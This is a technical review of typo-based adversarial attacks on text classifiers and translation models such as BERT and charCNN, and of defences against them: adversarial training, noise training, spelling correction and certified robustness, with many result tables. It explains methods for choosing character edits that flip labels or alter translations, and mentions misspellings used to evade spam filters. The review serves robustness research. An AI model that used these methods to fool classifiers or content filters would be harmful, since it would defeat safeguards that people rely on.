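# Adversarial training and certified defences against typos in language models

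## How typos become attacks, and how robustness is measured

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or favourable or unfavourable for a review. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples, and small changes in spelling can alter the label they give. Since 2017 researchers have pursued two broad remedies. Adversarial training uses a search to find altered texts on which the model performs poorly, and trains the model on them. A certified defence proves mathematically that no change up to a stated size can alter a given prediction. Both depend on a precise definition of a small change and a way to measure whether a model withstands one.

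*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A sentiment classifier labels it positive, but either changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" or dropping the "o" from "downbeat" makes the label negative. Anyone could make these typos by accident, but spammers have long misspelled words on purpose to get past filters while keeping the message readable, and internet users under automated censorship have adopted similar methods.

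A deliberate typo can do more damage than an accidental one because the attacker chooses which word to misspell. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) measured how much that choice matters for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers adapt to particular tasks with further training. BERT correctly labelled 92.9% of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. One typo in a random word reduced accuracy to 86.1%, while one in the most influential word, where changes most affect the model's error, reduced it to 69.0%. Even ten typos in the least influential words left it at 83.9%. The random-word figure probably overstates the harm from accidental typos, since the published algorithm tries the candidate typos for a selected word and stops at one that changes the label.

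### Counting the possible edits

The usual yardstick is the Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of edits that turns one string into another, where an edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one character. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, which introduces an attack called Charmer, illustrate it with the word "Hello". "Helo" and "Hallo" are each at distance 1, and "Haloo" is at distance 2. The formal definition compares two strings $S$ and $T$ from the left. If their first characters agree, drop both and go on. If they differ,

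$$d(S,T)=1+\min\{\,d(S_{2:},T_{2:}),\; d(S_{2:},T),\; d(S,T_{2:})\,\},$$

where $S_{2:}$ is $S$ without its first character, and the three options are a substitution, a deletion and an insertion. Once one string is empty, the distance is the length of what remains of the other. By this count "dwnbeat" is one edit away from "downbeat", but "beuatiful" is two edits away from "beautiful", because the definition has no operation for swapping neighbours.

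The number of strings within reach grows very quickly. Take a sentence of 100 characters and an alphabet of 60. The sentence has 201 slots: its 100 characters, the 99 gaps between them and the two ends. An attacker can put any of the 60 characters into a slot or leave it empty, which makes 61 options per slot. Filling a gap is an insertion, emptying a slot that held a character is a deletion, and overwriting a character is a substitution. This gives at most

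$$(60+1)\times(2\times 101-1)=12{,}261$$

candidates at one edit. The bound counts some strings twice (deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo"), though the number of distinct strings is still just under 12,000. At two edits the same bound from Abad Rocamora and colleagues is about 150 million, and at three it is close to two trillion. A sentence of this length is nothing unusual: the SST sentences in their experiments average 213.72 slots, or about 106 characters. Running a classifier on every candidate is tedious but possible at one edit, and hopeless for a whole test set at two or three.

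Before testing, researchers fix a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. Many choose a narrower set than a limit on Levenshtein distance would allow. Pruthi and colleagues permit changes only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and exempt very common words, because psycholinguistic studies suggest that people can still read words whose inner letters are jumbled. They also count a swap of two neighbouring letters as one change. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) permits one typo in every word, so a twenty-word sentence can contain up to twenty typos.

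Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allow only typos that replace a letter with one from a nearby key. They count 2,951 possible variants of the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to three typos. That is the number of ways to pick one, two or three of the sentence's 26 letters, which suggests that each letter had a single permitted replacement. If insertions and deletions were also allowed, with a free choice among 60 characters, the bound for three edits to the same sentence would be around 90 billion. A claim of robustness to "three typos" therefore means little without a definition of the permitted typos.

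### From letters to tokens

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are characters, whole words or pieces of words, depending on the model. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token.

BERT's tokenizer splits text at spaces and then cuts each word into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Sun and colleagues show that "robustness" becomes "robust" and "ness", and that the typo "robustnesss" only adds a third piece, "s". Other typos do more harm. When "inspire" becomes "inspird", the tokenizer produces "ins", "pi" and "rd", which are unrelated to the original word. One substitution can thus replace every token of a word, and if the number of pieces changes, all later tokens in the sentence change position.

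A word-level model maps any word outside its vocabulary to a single "unknown" token, so most misspellings of "beautiful" become the same input. An attacker can do little more than replace a word with that token. Pruthi and colleagues found that this limit makes word-level models more robust. When they tried all the single changes in their threat model, accuracy on SST fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a word-level network and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, whose word pieces gave the attacker many more distinct inputs to try.

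Models that work character by character are also vulnerable to typos. A substitution changes only one token, but the model builds its representation of each word from the characters, and that representation can change sharply. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed "local" to "loral" and found that the nearest words in the network's internal space became "moral" and "coral". They also changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the township of Soweto, and the classifier's label went from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

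### Training against the worst edit

Adversarial training tries to remove such failures by making the model practise on them. The standard formulation comes from work on images, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Adapted to text, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a text, $y$ is its correct label, $B(x)$ is the set of variants that the threat model allows, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers in the model that training adjusts. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner problem is an attack that searches for the allowed variant with the highest loss. The outer problem is training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss on these worst variants across the training examples. Each adjustment changes the model, so the search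 must be repeated for every batch of examples.

If the inner search found the maximum, a low enough loss would guarantee that no allowed change fools the model on those examples. For images, the search seems to work fairly well. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, so the attacker can follow the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) in small steps and pull the image back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They concede that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

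Text offers no small steps. Nothing lies between "d" and "P", and the gradient-following method does not combine with word-piece tokens, as Jones and colleagues point out. Attackers fall back on heuristics. HotFlip, for instance, uses the gradient to estimate what would happen if character $a$ became character $b$:

$$\text{estimated rise in loss}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}},$$

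where $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the input entries that switch each character on or off at that position. One forward and one backward pass through the network rank every possible substitution in the sentence. But the formula extends a local slope across a whole jump, so it can be wrong, and it does not reveal which edits work well together.

To combine edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search that kept the ten most promising partial attacks at every step. This was too slow to repeat throughout training, so they trained on a cruder attack that applied all the top-ranked substitutions at once after a single pass. They left out insertions and deletions because these take longer to generate. The beam search succeeded on 98.16% of inputs before adversarial training and 69.32% afterwards. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed the remaining weakness mainly to the test attack being strictly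 stronger than the training attack. The evaluation covered only substitutions, so the improvement was shown for just one of the three kinds of edit.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did not try adversarial training, because a search at each training step would have been too slow. A single run of the attack they used took more than three hours on 1,000 film reviews.

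Noise training avoids the search. It adds random errors to the training text and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim R(x)}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big],$$

where $R(x)$ is a random process that makes typos. The maximum has become an average. For accidental typos that is arguably the right target, since a user's slip is more or less a random draw. Against an attacker it leaves a large hole. Suppose that exactly one of the 12,261 candidates in the earlier example flips the prediction. A model that sees one random candidate in each of ten passes over the data has less than one chance in a thousand of ever meeting it, while an attacker who tries them all is certain to find it. The HotFlip experiments point the same way. Training on character changes that made no use of the model's gradients left the attack success rate at 95.63%, hardly below the starting point.

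### Four measures and their order

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a model labels correctly. The quantity that matters under attack is robust accuracy, the share of texts that the model labels correctly under every change in the threat model. Jones and colleagues write it for a model $f$ as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\Big].$$

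The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the minimum is 0 if the model gets even one allowed variant wrong. Computing the minimum directly requires checking every variant, and there are usually too many, as the counts above show.

Most experiments report accuracy under attack, which is how often the model is still right after one particular attack is run on each text. The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled texts whose label the attack changes, and it can be calculated from the accuracy before and after the attack. When Sun and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, the attack success rate was 23.9 out of 92.9, or about 26%. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of label within the stated distance.

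These measures always stand in the same order:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Robust accuracy lies between the share of texts proved safe and the accuracy under attack. A text with a valid proof survives every allowed change, so it counts towards robust accuracy, and a text that survives every allowed change also survives those the attack tries. The three figures can differ because an attack can miss a harmful variant and a proof method can fail on a safe text. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 texts correctly. An attack flips 30 of them, so accuracy under attack is 60% and the attack success rate is 33%. A perfect search would flip ten more, so robust accuracy is 50%. The proof method succeeds on 35 texts. Without the perfect search, an experimenter knows only that robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%.

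Jia and colleagues measured both ends of this range for the same networks. In their threat model, the attacker replaces words with similar words rather than adding typos, but the same reasoning applies to typos. The figures are for a convolutional network tested on 1,000 IMDB film reviews.

| How the network was trained | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1% | 7.9% |
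| Added texts with random substitutions | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Training on a provable bound on the worst case | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the network in the last row, robust accuracy on these reviews is known to within a percentage point, but clean accuracy fell to 81%, from 89% with ordinary training. For the network with random substitutions, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure, or a sharper proof method might raise the lower one, and the experiment doesn't show which. Low certified accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that a model is fragile, and high accuracy under attack is only weak evidence that it is robust.

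Certified accuracy must also be stated for a particular edit distance. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two on a collection of news items. The certified radius of a single text is the largest number of edits for which the proof holds.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is stable however much the text is changed, but it is wrong about every bad review. Certified accuracy therefore counts only texts whose predictions are both certified and correct. In use, though, nobody knows the correct label in advance, and a certified prediction may still be wrong.

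A classifier should sometimes change its label after a one-character edit. "This film is not funny" and "This film is now funny" differ by one letter, and a classifier that gives both the same label has made a mistake. Attack studies usually exclude such cases. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed an edit only if it did not produce another word in the vocabulary, and their human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. In a similar check by Pruthi and colleagues, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment. But a certificate that covers every string within one edit also covers the variants whose correct label has changed.

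## Training on noisy text, 2017–2019

Early experiments with misspelled text used typos generated at random or collected from human errors, rather than typos chosen by an attacker. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, tested networks that label each word with its part of speech and grammatical form. On English text, accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% when they replaced a tenth of the characters at random, swapped neighbouring characters at a similar rate, or scrambled the inner letters of every word. Training on matching noise brought accuracy back above 90% and lowered it only slightly on clean text. The gains did not always extend to other types of noise. Training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambled words by about ten points but slightly lowered it on text with replaced characters. A difference between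 training and test text in the type of error could reduce accuracy more than a difference in the number of errors.

### Five kinds of noise in translation

Translation is a harder test, because the network must produce a whole sentence rather than one label per word. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) translated transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English, using three systems that divide text differently. Nematus reads pieces of words, and char2char reads and writes single characters. charCNN keeps words as units but computes each word's vector from its letters. It does this with a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors called filters along the word. Belinkov and Bisk used pretrained versions of Nematus and char2char for German and Czech, and trained charCNN on between 122,000 and 235,000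 sentences per language.

They then altered the source sentences in five ways:

- An adjacent swap exchanges one pair of neighbouring inner letters in every word of at least four letters ("noise" becomes "nosie").
- A middle scramble shuffles all the letters between the first and the last ("nisoe").
- A full scramble shuffles every letter ("iones").
- A keyboard error replaces one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").
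- A natural error replaces a word with a misspelling that a person has actually made.

The natural errors came from Wikipedia's edit history for French, from Wikipedia and language learners' texts for German, and from corrected essays by non-native speakers for Czech. Each collection served as a look-up table, and words without an entry stayed unchanged. The tables covered 41% of the words in the French test text, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech.

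The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in a translation overlap with those in a human reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the systems were trained only on clean text.

| System | Language | Clean | Adjacent swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | French | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
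| charCNN | German | 34.79 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| charCNN | Czech | 25.99 | 6.56 | 6.67 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| char2char | German | 29.97 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| char2char | Czech | 25.71 | 3.90 | 4.24 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Nematus | German | 34.22 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Nematus | Czech | 29.65 | 2.94 | 4.09 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

One wrong key per word reduced Nematus's score on German to almost nothing. Natural errors lowered the score least, but they also altered the fewest words. Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of German words altered, and at similar shares most of the difference disappeared. Nematus scored 10.68 with natural errors in about 38% of the tokens, and between 7 and 9.5 with letter swaps in 36% to 41% of them. Swaps in only about one token in twenty still cut the score from 34.22 to 29.86.

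Belinkov and Bisk tested spelling correction as a remedy by running text with natural errors through Google Translate, with and without Google's spell-checker, always accepting the checker's first suggestion. For French, the errors lowered the score from 43.3 to 16.7, and correction raised it only to 21.4. For German, the errors lowered it from 38.7 to 18.6, and correction raised it to 25.0. For Czech, correction lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2, since the checker often offered a long list of possible inflected forms.

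### Robust to the noise in the training set

Belinkov and Bisk replaced the training text with a noisy copy of the same size. They made one copy for each kind of noise and kept it fixed throughout training. For mixtures of noise, they picked one kind at random for each sentence. The table gives the French results for charCNN, with an average over the six test conditions. The average in the first row is calculated from their scores.

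| Training text | Clean | Adjacent swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 | 15.03 |
| Adjacent swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 | 23.20 |
| Middle scramble | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 | 25.77 |
| Full scramble | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 | 29.60 |
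| Keyboard | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 | 19.10 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 | 15.54 |
| Full scramble and keyboard | 39.23 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 | 35.51 |
| Full scramble, keyboard and natural | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 | 35.70 |

Each network did well on the kind of noise it was trained on and mostly failed on the others. The network trained on full scrambles also handled swaps, scoring 39.46, but the one trained on swaps scored 2.72 on full scrambles, hardly above the 1.71 of a network trained without noise. This asymmetry makes sense because full scrambles include the swaps. The word "noise" has only two possible inner swaps, and both are among the 120 orders that a full scramble can produce, so training on swaps alone covers almost none of the others.

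Training on keyboard errors did not improve performance on scrambled words, and training on scrambled words worsened performance on keyboard errors. Training on artificial noise did not help with natural errors. The five networks trained only on artificial noise scored between 16.43 and 18.71 on them, close to the 17.42 of the network trained on clean text. The German and Czech results followed the same pattern.

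The three-way mixture scored three to four points below the specialist network on full scrambles, keyboard errors and natural errors, but it had the best average in all three languages. Its lead was tiny in French, where the mixture of scrambles and keyboard errors averaged 35.51 without training on natural errors, because the average counts scrambling three times and natural errors once. On natural errors alone, the three-way mixture scored 31.77 and the two-way mixture 18.71, a gap that matters far more to a user whose text contains human mistakes. Training on the three-way mixture also lowered scores on clean text, from 42.54 to 36.97 in French, from 34.79 to 31.29 in German and from 25.99 to 21.30 in Czech.

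The high score for natural training on natural errors may be misleading because the training and test misspellings came from the same look-up tables. The German table holds 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or around 3,400 in all, so a network could do well by memorising them. Belinkov and Bisk found that the share of test words missing from the training text was similar for natural errors and clean text, which suggests that most of the misspellings in the test had already appeared in training.

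They also sorted about 40 of the German errors by hand. Of these, 34% were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were omitted letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of the four artificial kinds of noise imitates the sound of a word or changes its length.

### What the architecture allows

If scrambling is the problem, one answer is a network that cannot see the order of letters. Belinkov and Bisk built one by giving each letter a vector $c_i$ and representing a word of $n$ letters by the average:

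$$w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i .$$

"Noise" and "iones" then have the same vector, so scrambling has no effect. On French, the averaging model scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled text, about eight points below charCNN on clean text but far above it on scrambled text. Keyboard errors reduced the French score to 4.27 and natural errors to 12.58. The model scored only 3.73 on Czech, possibly because Czech word forms are more complex.

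Noise training didn't reliably fix this. Training on keyboard errors raised the French score on such errors to 29.75, but the German score only to 8.84. The French model trained on the three-way mixture scored about 3 on every test. Some of these failures look like failed training runs rather than limits of the design. Scrambling doesn't affect an averaging model, so training one on a mixture of scrambles and keyboard errors amounts to training it on clean text and keyboard errors. Yet in French that mixture scored 13.60 on scrambled text, compared with 34.26 for clean training and 31.88 for keyboard training. In German the mixture did much better than keyboard training alone (26.59 against 10.04). Belinkov and Bisk don't explain these differences.

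CharCNN has more room to adapt. Each of its 1,000 filters looks at six letters at a time and computes

$$h_t=\tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{6}a_k\cdot c_{t+k-1}+b\Big),$$

where $t$ is the position of the window in the word and training sets the weights $a_1,\dots,a_6$ and the constant $b$. The word's vector keeps the largest value that each filter reaches anywhere in the word. If the six weights differ, the filter responds to letters in a particular order. If they are equal, the sum depends only on which letters are in the window, and the filter behaves much like the averaging model. A single network can contain filters of both sorts. A wrong letter also leaves every window that does not include it unchanged, whereas it always shifts an average.

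Belinkov and Bisk tested this explanation by measuring how much the weights varied across the six positions. The variation was very small after training on full scrambles, large after training on keyboard or natural errors, and in between for the mixture. So the network had apparently come close to averaging when letter order carried no information, and had kept order-sensitive filters when it did. The measurement fits the explanation but doesn't prove that those filters produce the robustness.

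### Choosing the edits with gradients

HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, chooses edits by their estimated effect on the loss instead of using random noise. In a made-up example, the gradient of the loss at some position is 1.7 for the input entry "P" and 0.2 for the current character, "d". The estimated effect of replacing "d" with "P" is then 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5.

Without gradients, an attacker would have to run the network once for each candidate edit. A text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 60 has 5,900 possible substitutions, so a search that keeps ten partial attacks and makes ten edits would need up to 590,000 runs. HotFlip ranks every substitution with one forward and one backward pass, so the same search needs about 100 of each. Insertions take more computation because HotFlip treats each one as a chain of substitutions. The new letter takes a position, every later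 letter in the word moves one place to the right, and HotFlip adds up the differences at all of these positions to get its estimate.

Even 100 passes per text are too many for adversarial training, so Ebrahimi and colleagues used a one-step shortcut that changed 20% of the characters in each text. They trained their classifier on 120,000 news items to sort news into four categories. Adversarial training cut the beam search's success rate from 98% to 69% and reduced the share of clean items mislabelled from 8.27% to 7.65%. If the success rate is a share of correctly labelled items, accuracy under attack rose from below 2% to about 28%. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error unacceptable.

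In this experiment, training on real edits chosen with gradients gave a lower clean error and a lower attack success rate than two other kinds of training. Training on random character replacements barely hindered the attack and raised the clean error to 8.60%. An earlier method, which adds worst-case noise to the character vectors without producing any real text, left a clean error of 8.03% and an attack success rate of 87.43%.

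### Noise-trained translators under attack

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, then used gradient-chosen edits to attack a charCNN translator similar to those Belinkov and Bisk had trained. They used the same noise scripts and a version of HotFlip that covers substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps. The gradient estimates were far from exact. Their rank correlation with the true rise in loss was 0.61 over the German test sentences, with one substitution in every word.

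Their training attack changes every word in parallel, using the best-ranked edit for each. Training this way took three times as long as ordinary training. They trained another network on random edits of the same four types, in proportions copied from natural errors. The French BLEU scores were:

| Training text | Clean | Natural | Keyboard | Full scramble | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
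|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Full scramble, keyboard and natural | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Gradient-chosen edits, natural and full scramble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

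The network trained on the three-way mixture, which had looked robust to everything, fell to 7.08 under gradient-chosen edits, close to the score of a network without noise training. The German and Czech scores fell to about 6. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixture, because Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the chosen edits to test text that already contained the mixture's own noise, while the networks in the first and fourth rows faced edits to clean text. But the mixture-trained network also scored only 12.05 on random edits, which required no knowledge of the network. Its training had largely lacked insertions and deletions at random places, and had not given it a general tolerance for misspelling.

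Training on gradient-chosen edits transferred better than any of the random methods. It improved the scores on natural and keyboard errors, although it included neither, and lowered the score on clean text by 0.4 points. It did not transfer to full scrambles, where the model scored 7.78, so the combined training in the last row had to include them. The score of 31.94 on gradient-chosen edits may overstate the model's robustness, since the test used the same one-step attack as the training. In the news experiment, a beam search overcame most of the protection from one-step training, but the translation experiment did not test against beam search.

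A fall in BLEU also doesn't show how precise an attack can be. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to remove a chosen word from the translation of a French sentence, they had to edit 1.9 characters on average using gradients, compared with 7.7 when editing at random. They also changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in a translation by making a few edits to the German sentence. Noise training provides little evidence about how well a model resists such targeted attacks.

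### Swaps that preserve the meaning

Adversarial training can go wrong if the edit changes what the sentence means, because the network then learns to give the old translation for a new meaning. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, compared two gradient-guided attacks with this problem in mind. An unconstrained attack could replace a word with any other word in the vocabulary, and changed the French "Pourquoi" ("why") to "construisant" ("building"). Their CharSwap attack could only swap neighbouring inner letters to make a word outside the vocabulary, such as "Puorquoi", or repeat the last letter if no swap worked.

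They trained a word-level translator on the combined loss

$$L'(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\,L(x,y)+\alpha\,L(\hat{x},y),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the sentence $x$ after the attack has changed three words, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the altered sentence. With $\alpha=1$ the network trains on altered sentences alone.

CharSwap training with $\alpha=1$ left BLEU on clean text almost unchanged, going from 22.89 to 23.00 for Czech, from 28.61 to 28.45 for German and from 35.28 to 35.33 for French. Unconstrained training lowered all three scores by 1.3 to 1.6 points. To measure robustness, Michel and colleagues used chrF, a score based on shared character sequences that matched human judgements better than BLEU did. A CharSwap attack reduced the chrF score of translations by about 24% before CharSwap training and by about 16% after it. Unconstrained training made this loss slightly larger. With $\alpha=0.5$,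 clean BLEU rose a little in all three languages, but the protection was weaker.

The loss on clean text that Belinkov and Bisk saw is therefore not inevitable. But the word-level design makes this an easy case, because the network represents all unknown words the same way and only has to learn to translate around a gap. A network that reads letters does not have this shortcut. Michel and colleagues note that the method resembles word dropout, which deletes words at random during training. The same training would probably help against other misspellings, though they did not test this.

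### Artificial noise that helped with human errors

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) provided the strongest evidence against Belinkov and Bisk's conclusion in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, which used the same languages and mostly the same collections of natural errors. They left each training word unchanged with a probability of 60% and otherwise applied one random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, each with a probability of 10%. They drew new noise on every pass over the data and used natural errors only for testing. Their translator was a transformer, the design behind most later language models, with a convolutional network that built word vectors from letters.

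| Language | Words misspelled in the test | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 9.72% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| German | 39.36% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 13.47% | 30.48 | 34.07 |
| French | 53.74% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 6.14% | 24.31 | 24.91 |
| Czech | 24.53% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

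Noise training recovered between 19% and 54% of the BLEU points lost to the errors, and changed clean scores by less than one point. When 39% of the words contained errors, German translation still scored about ten points lower than on clean text.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result mainly to deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk had left out. Both change the length of a word and the distances between its letters. On German text with the most errors, training with deletions alone raised the score from 12.49 to 17.39, insertions alone raised it to 15.00, and the full mixture raised it to 23.34. Removing deletions from the mixture lowered the score to 14.96, while removing swaps lowered it by only 0.27 points. The kinds of noise were also more effective in combination. Training with substitutions alone slightly lowered the score, but removing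 them from the mixture lowered it by 3.11 points.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou had also trained on random deletions and insertions. Their score on natural errors rose by only 2.4 points in French and 3.0 in German, and clean scores fell by about three. Karpukhin and colleagues also left most words in each sentence intact, while Belinkov and Bisk altered every word their noise could change, so the later network had more undamaged context to learn from. That network was also of a different kind, and fresh noise on each pass gave it a greater variety of misspellings than one fixed copy could. Only the choice of edit types was tested separately, so it is unclear how much each of the other differences contributed.

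Karpukhin and colleagues also tried natural training, but they trained on one part of the natural misspellings and tested on another. The network did about as well as one trained without noise, perhaps because the human errors were too few and too uniform. This makes it more likely that Belinkov and Bisk's natural training had mostly taught their network particular misspellings. Varied artificial noise prepared the network better for human errors it had never seen.

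The benefit still depended on how closely the artificial edits resembled real ones. A single random edit of the four types could account for 66% of the German errors but only about 36% of the French. At the highest error rates, training on noise recovered 50% of the lost score in German and 28% in French. Czech was an exception. Single edits could account for 55% of its errors, mostly substitutions, but training recovered only 21% of the lost score. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that random letters may not imitate the substitutions people make very well.

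On Reddit posts, the same training made no clear difference. The French to English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1, and the English to French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6. Ordinary typos are not especially common in these posts, which are full of new words, slang and emoticons. A shortening such as "catho" for "catholique" is five deletions away from the standard spelling. In *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019) recovered part of the loss on such text with artificial noise designed to imitate social media. According to Karpukhin and colleagues, that noise included random emoticons and profanity as well as character edits, and the experiments did not isolate the effect of the spelling changes.

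## Adversarial training and spelling correction for pretrained models, 2019–2020

The translation models trained on noisy text saw misspellings from the start. BERT is first trained at length on ordinary text, and its users then only fine-tune it, training it a little further on a much smaller labelled dataset. It was unclear whether adding typos during fine-tuning would protect it. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues tested this and compared it with correcting the spelling of the input while leaving the classifier unchanged.

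### One edit, tried exhaustively

Their attack uses four kinds of edit within a word. A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters, a drop removes a letter, an addition inserts one, and a keyboard edit replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. With a budget of one edit, the search tries every allowed edit in the sentence until one changes the predicted label. Because this search is exhaustive, the remaining accuracy is the exact robust accuracy for this threat model rather than an upper bound.

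The number of possible pairs of edits grows with the square of the sentence's length, so trying them all would take too long. The two-edit search instead keeps the single edit that leaves the classifier least confident, then tries every allowed edit on the remaining words. It can miss two edits that have little effect separately but change the label together, so the two-edit figures may overstate robustness.

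A single edit of any of the four kinds lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 45.8%, and a second edit lowered it to 24.6%. Random guessing would score about 50%. When only one kind of edit was allowed, a single addition lowered accuracy to 46.2% and a single swap to 64.1%. The number of options probably explains much of this difference. An eight-letter word allows five inner swaps and six drops, but up to 182 additions with a 26-letter alphabet.

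Sun and colleagues found the reverse for BERT, with insertions doing the least harm and keyboard slips the most. Their typos followed the layout of the keyboard, which probably left far fewer insertions to choose from, and an extra letter, as in "applee", often changes the word pieces very little. An attacker who can insert any letter anywhere can search for the insertions that change them more.

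### What retraining recovered

For noise training, Pruthi and colleagues doubled the training set with copies that each contained one random edit, then fine-tuned BERT further. For adversarial training, they added altered texts that the current classifier got wrong, fine-tuned BERT again, and repeated this until accuracy under attack stopped improving on held-out reviews. They compared both methods with After the Deadline, an open-source spelling corrector, and with three versions of their own word recogniser. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy in per cent after one edit, then after two.

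| Attack | No defence | Noise training | Adversarial training | After the Deadline | Recogniser, pass-through | Recogniser, background model | Recogniser, neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.3 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Swap | 64.1 / 47.4 | 68.3 / 50.6 | 69.2 / 52.9 | 84.5 / 84.5 | 85.5 / 83.9 | 89.1 / 89.1 | 88.3 / 88.3 |
| Drop | 59.2 / 39.9 | 62.7 / 39.9 | 63.6 / 40.5 | 73.0 / 64.0 | 78.9 / 75.0 | 79.3 / 76.5 | 81.1 / 79.5 |
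| Addition | 46.2 / 26.4 | 43.6 / 17.0 | 50.0 / 22.0 | 77.0 / 69.5 | 70.4 / 64.4 | 76.5 / 71.0 | 78.0 / 74.0 |
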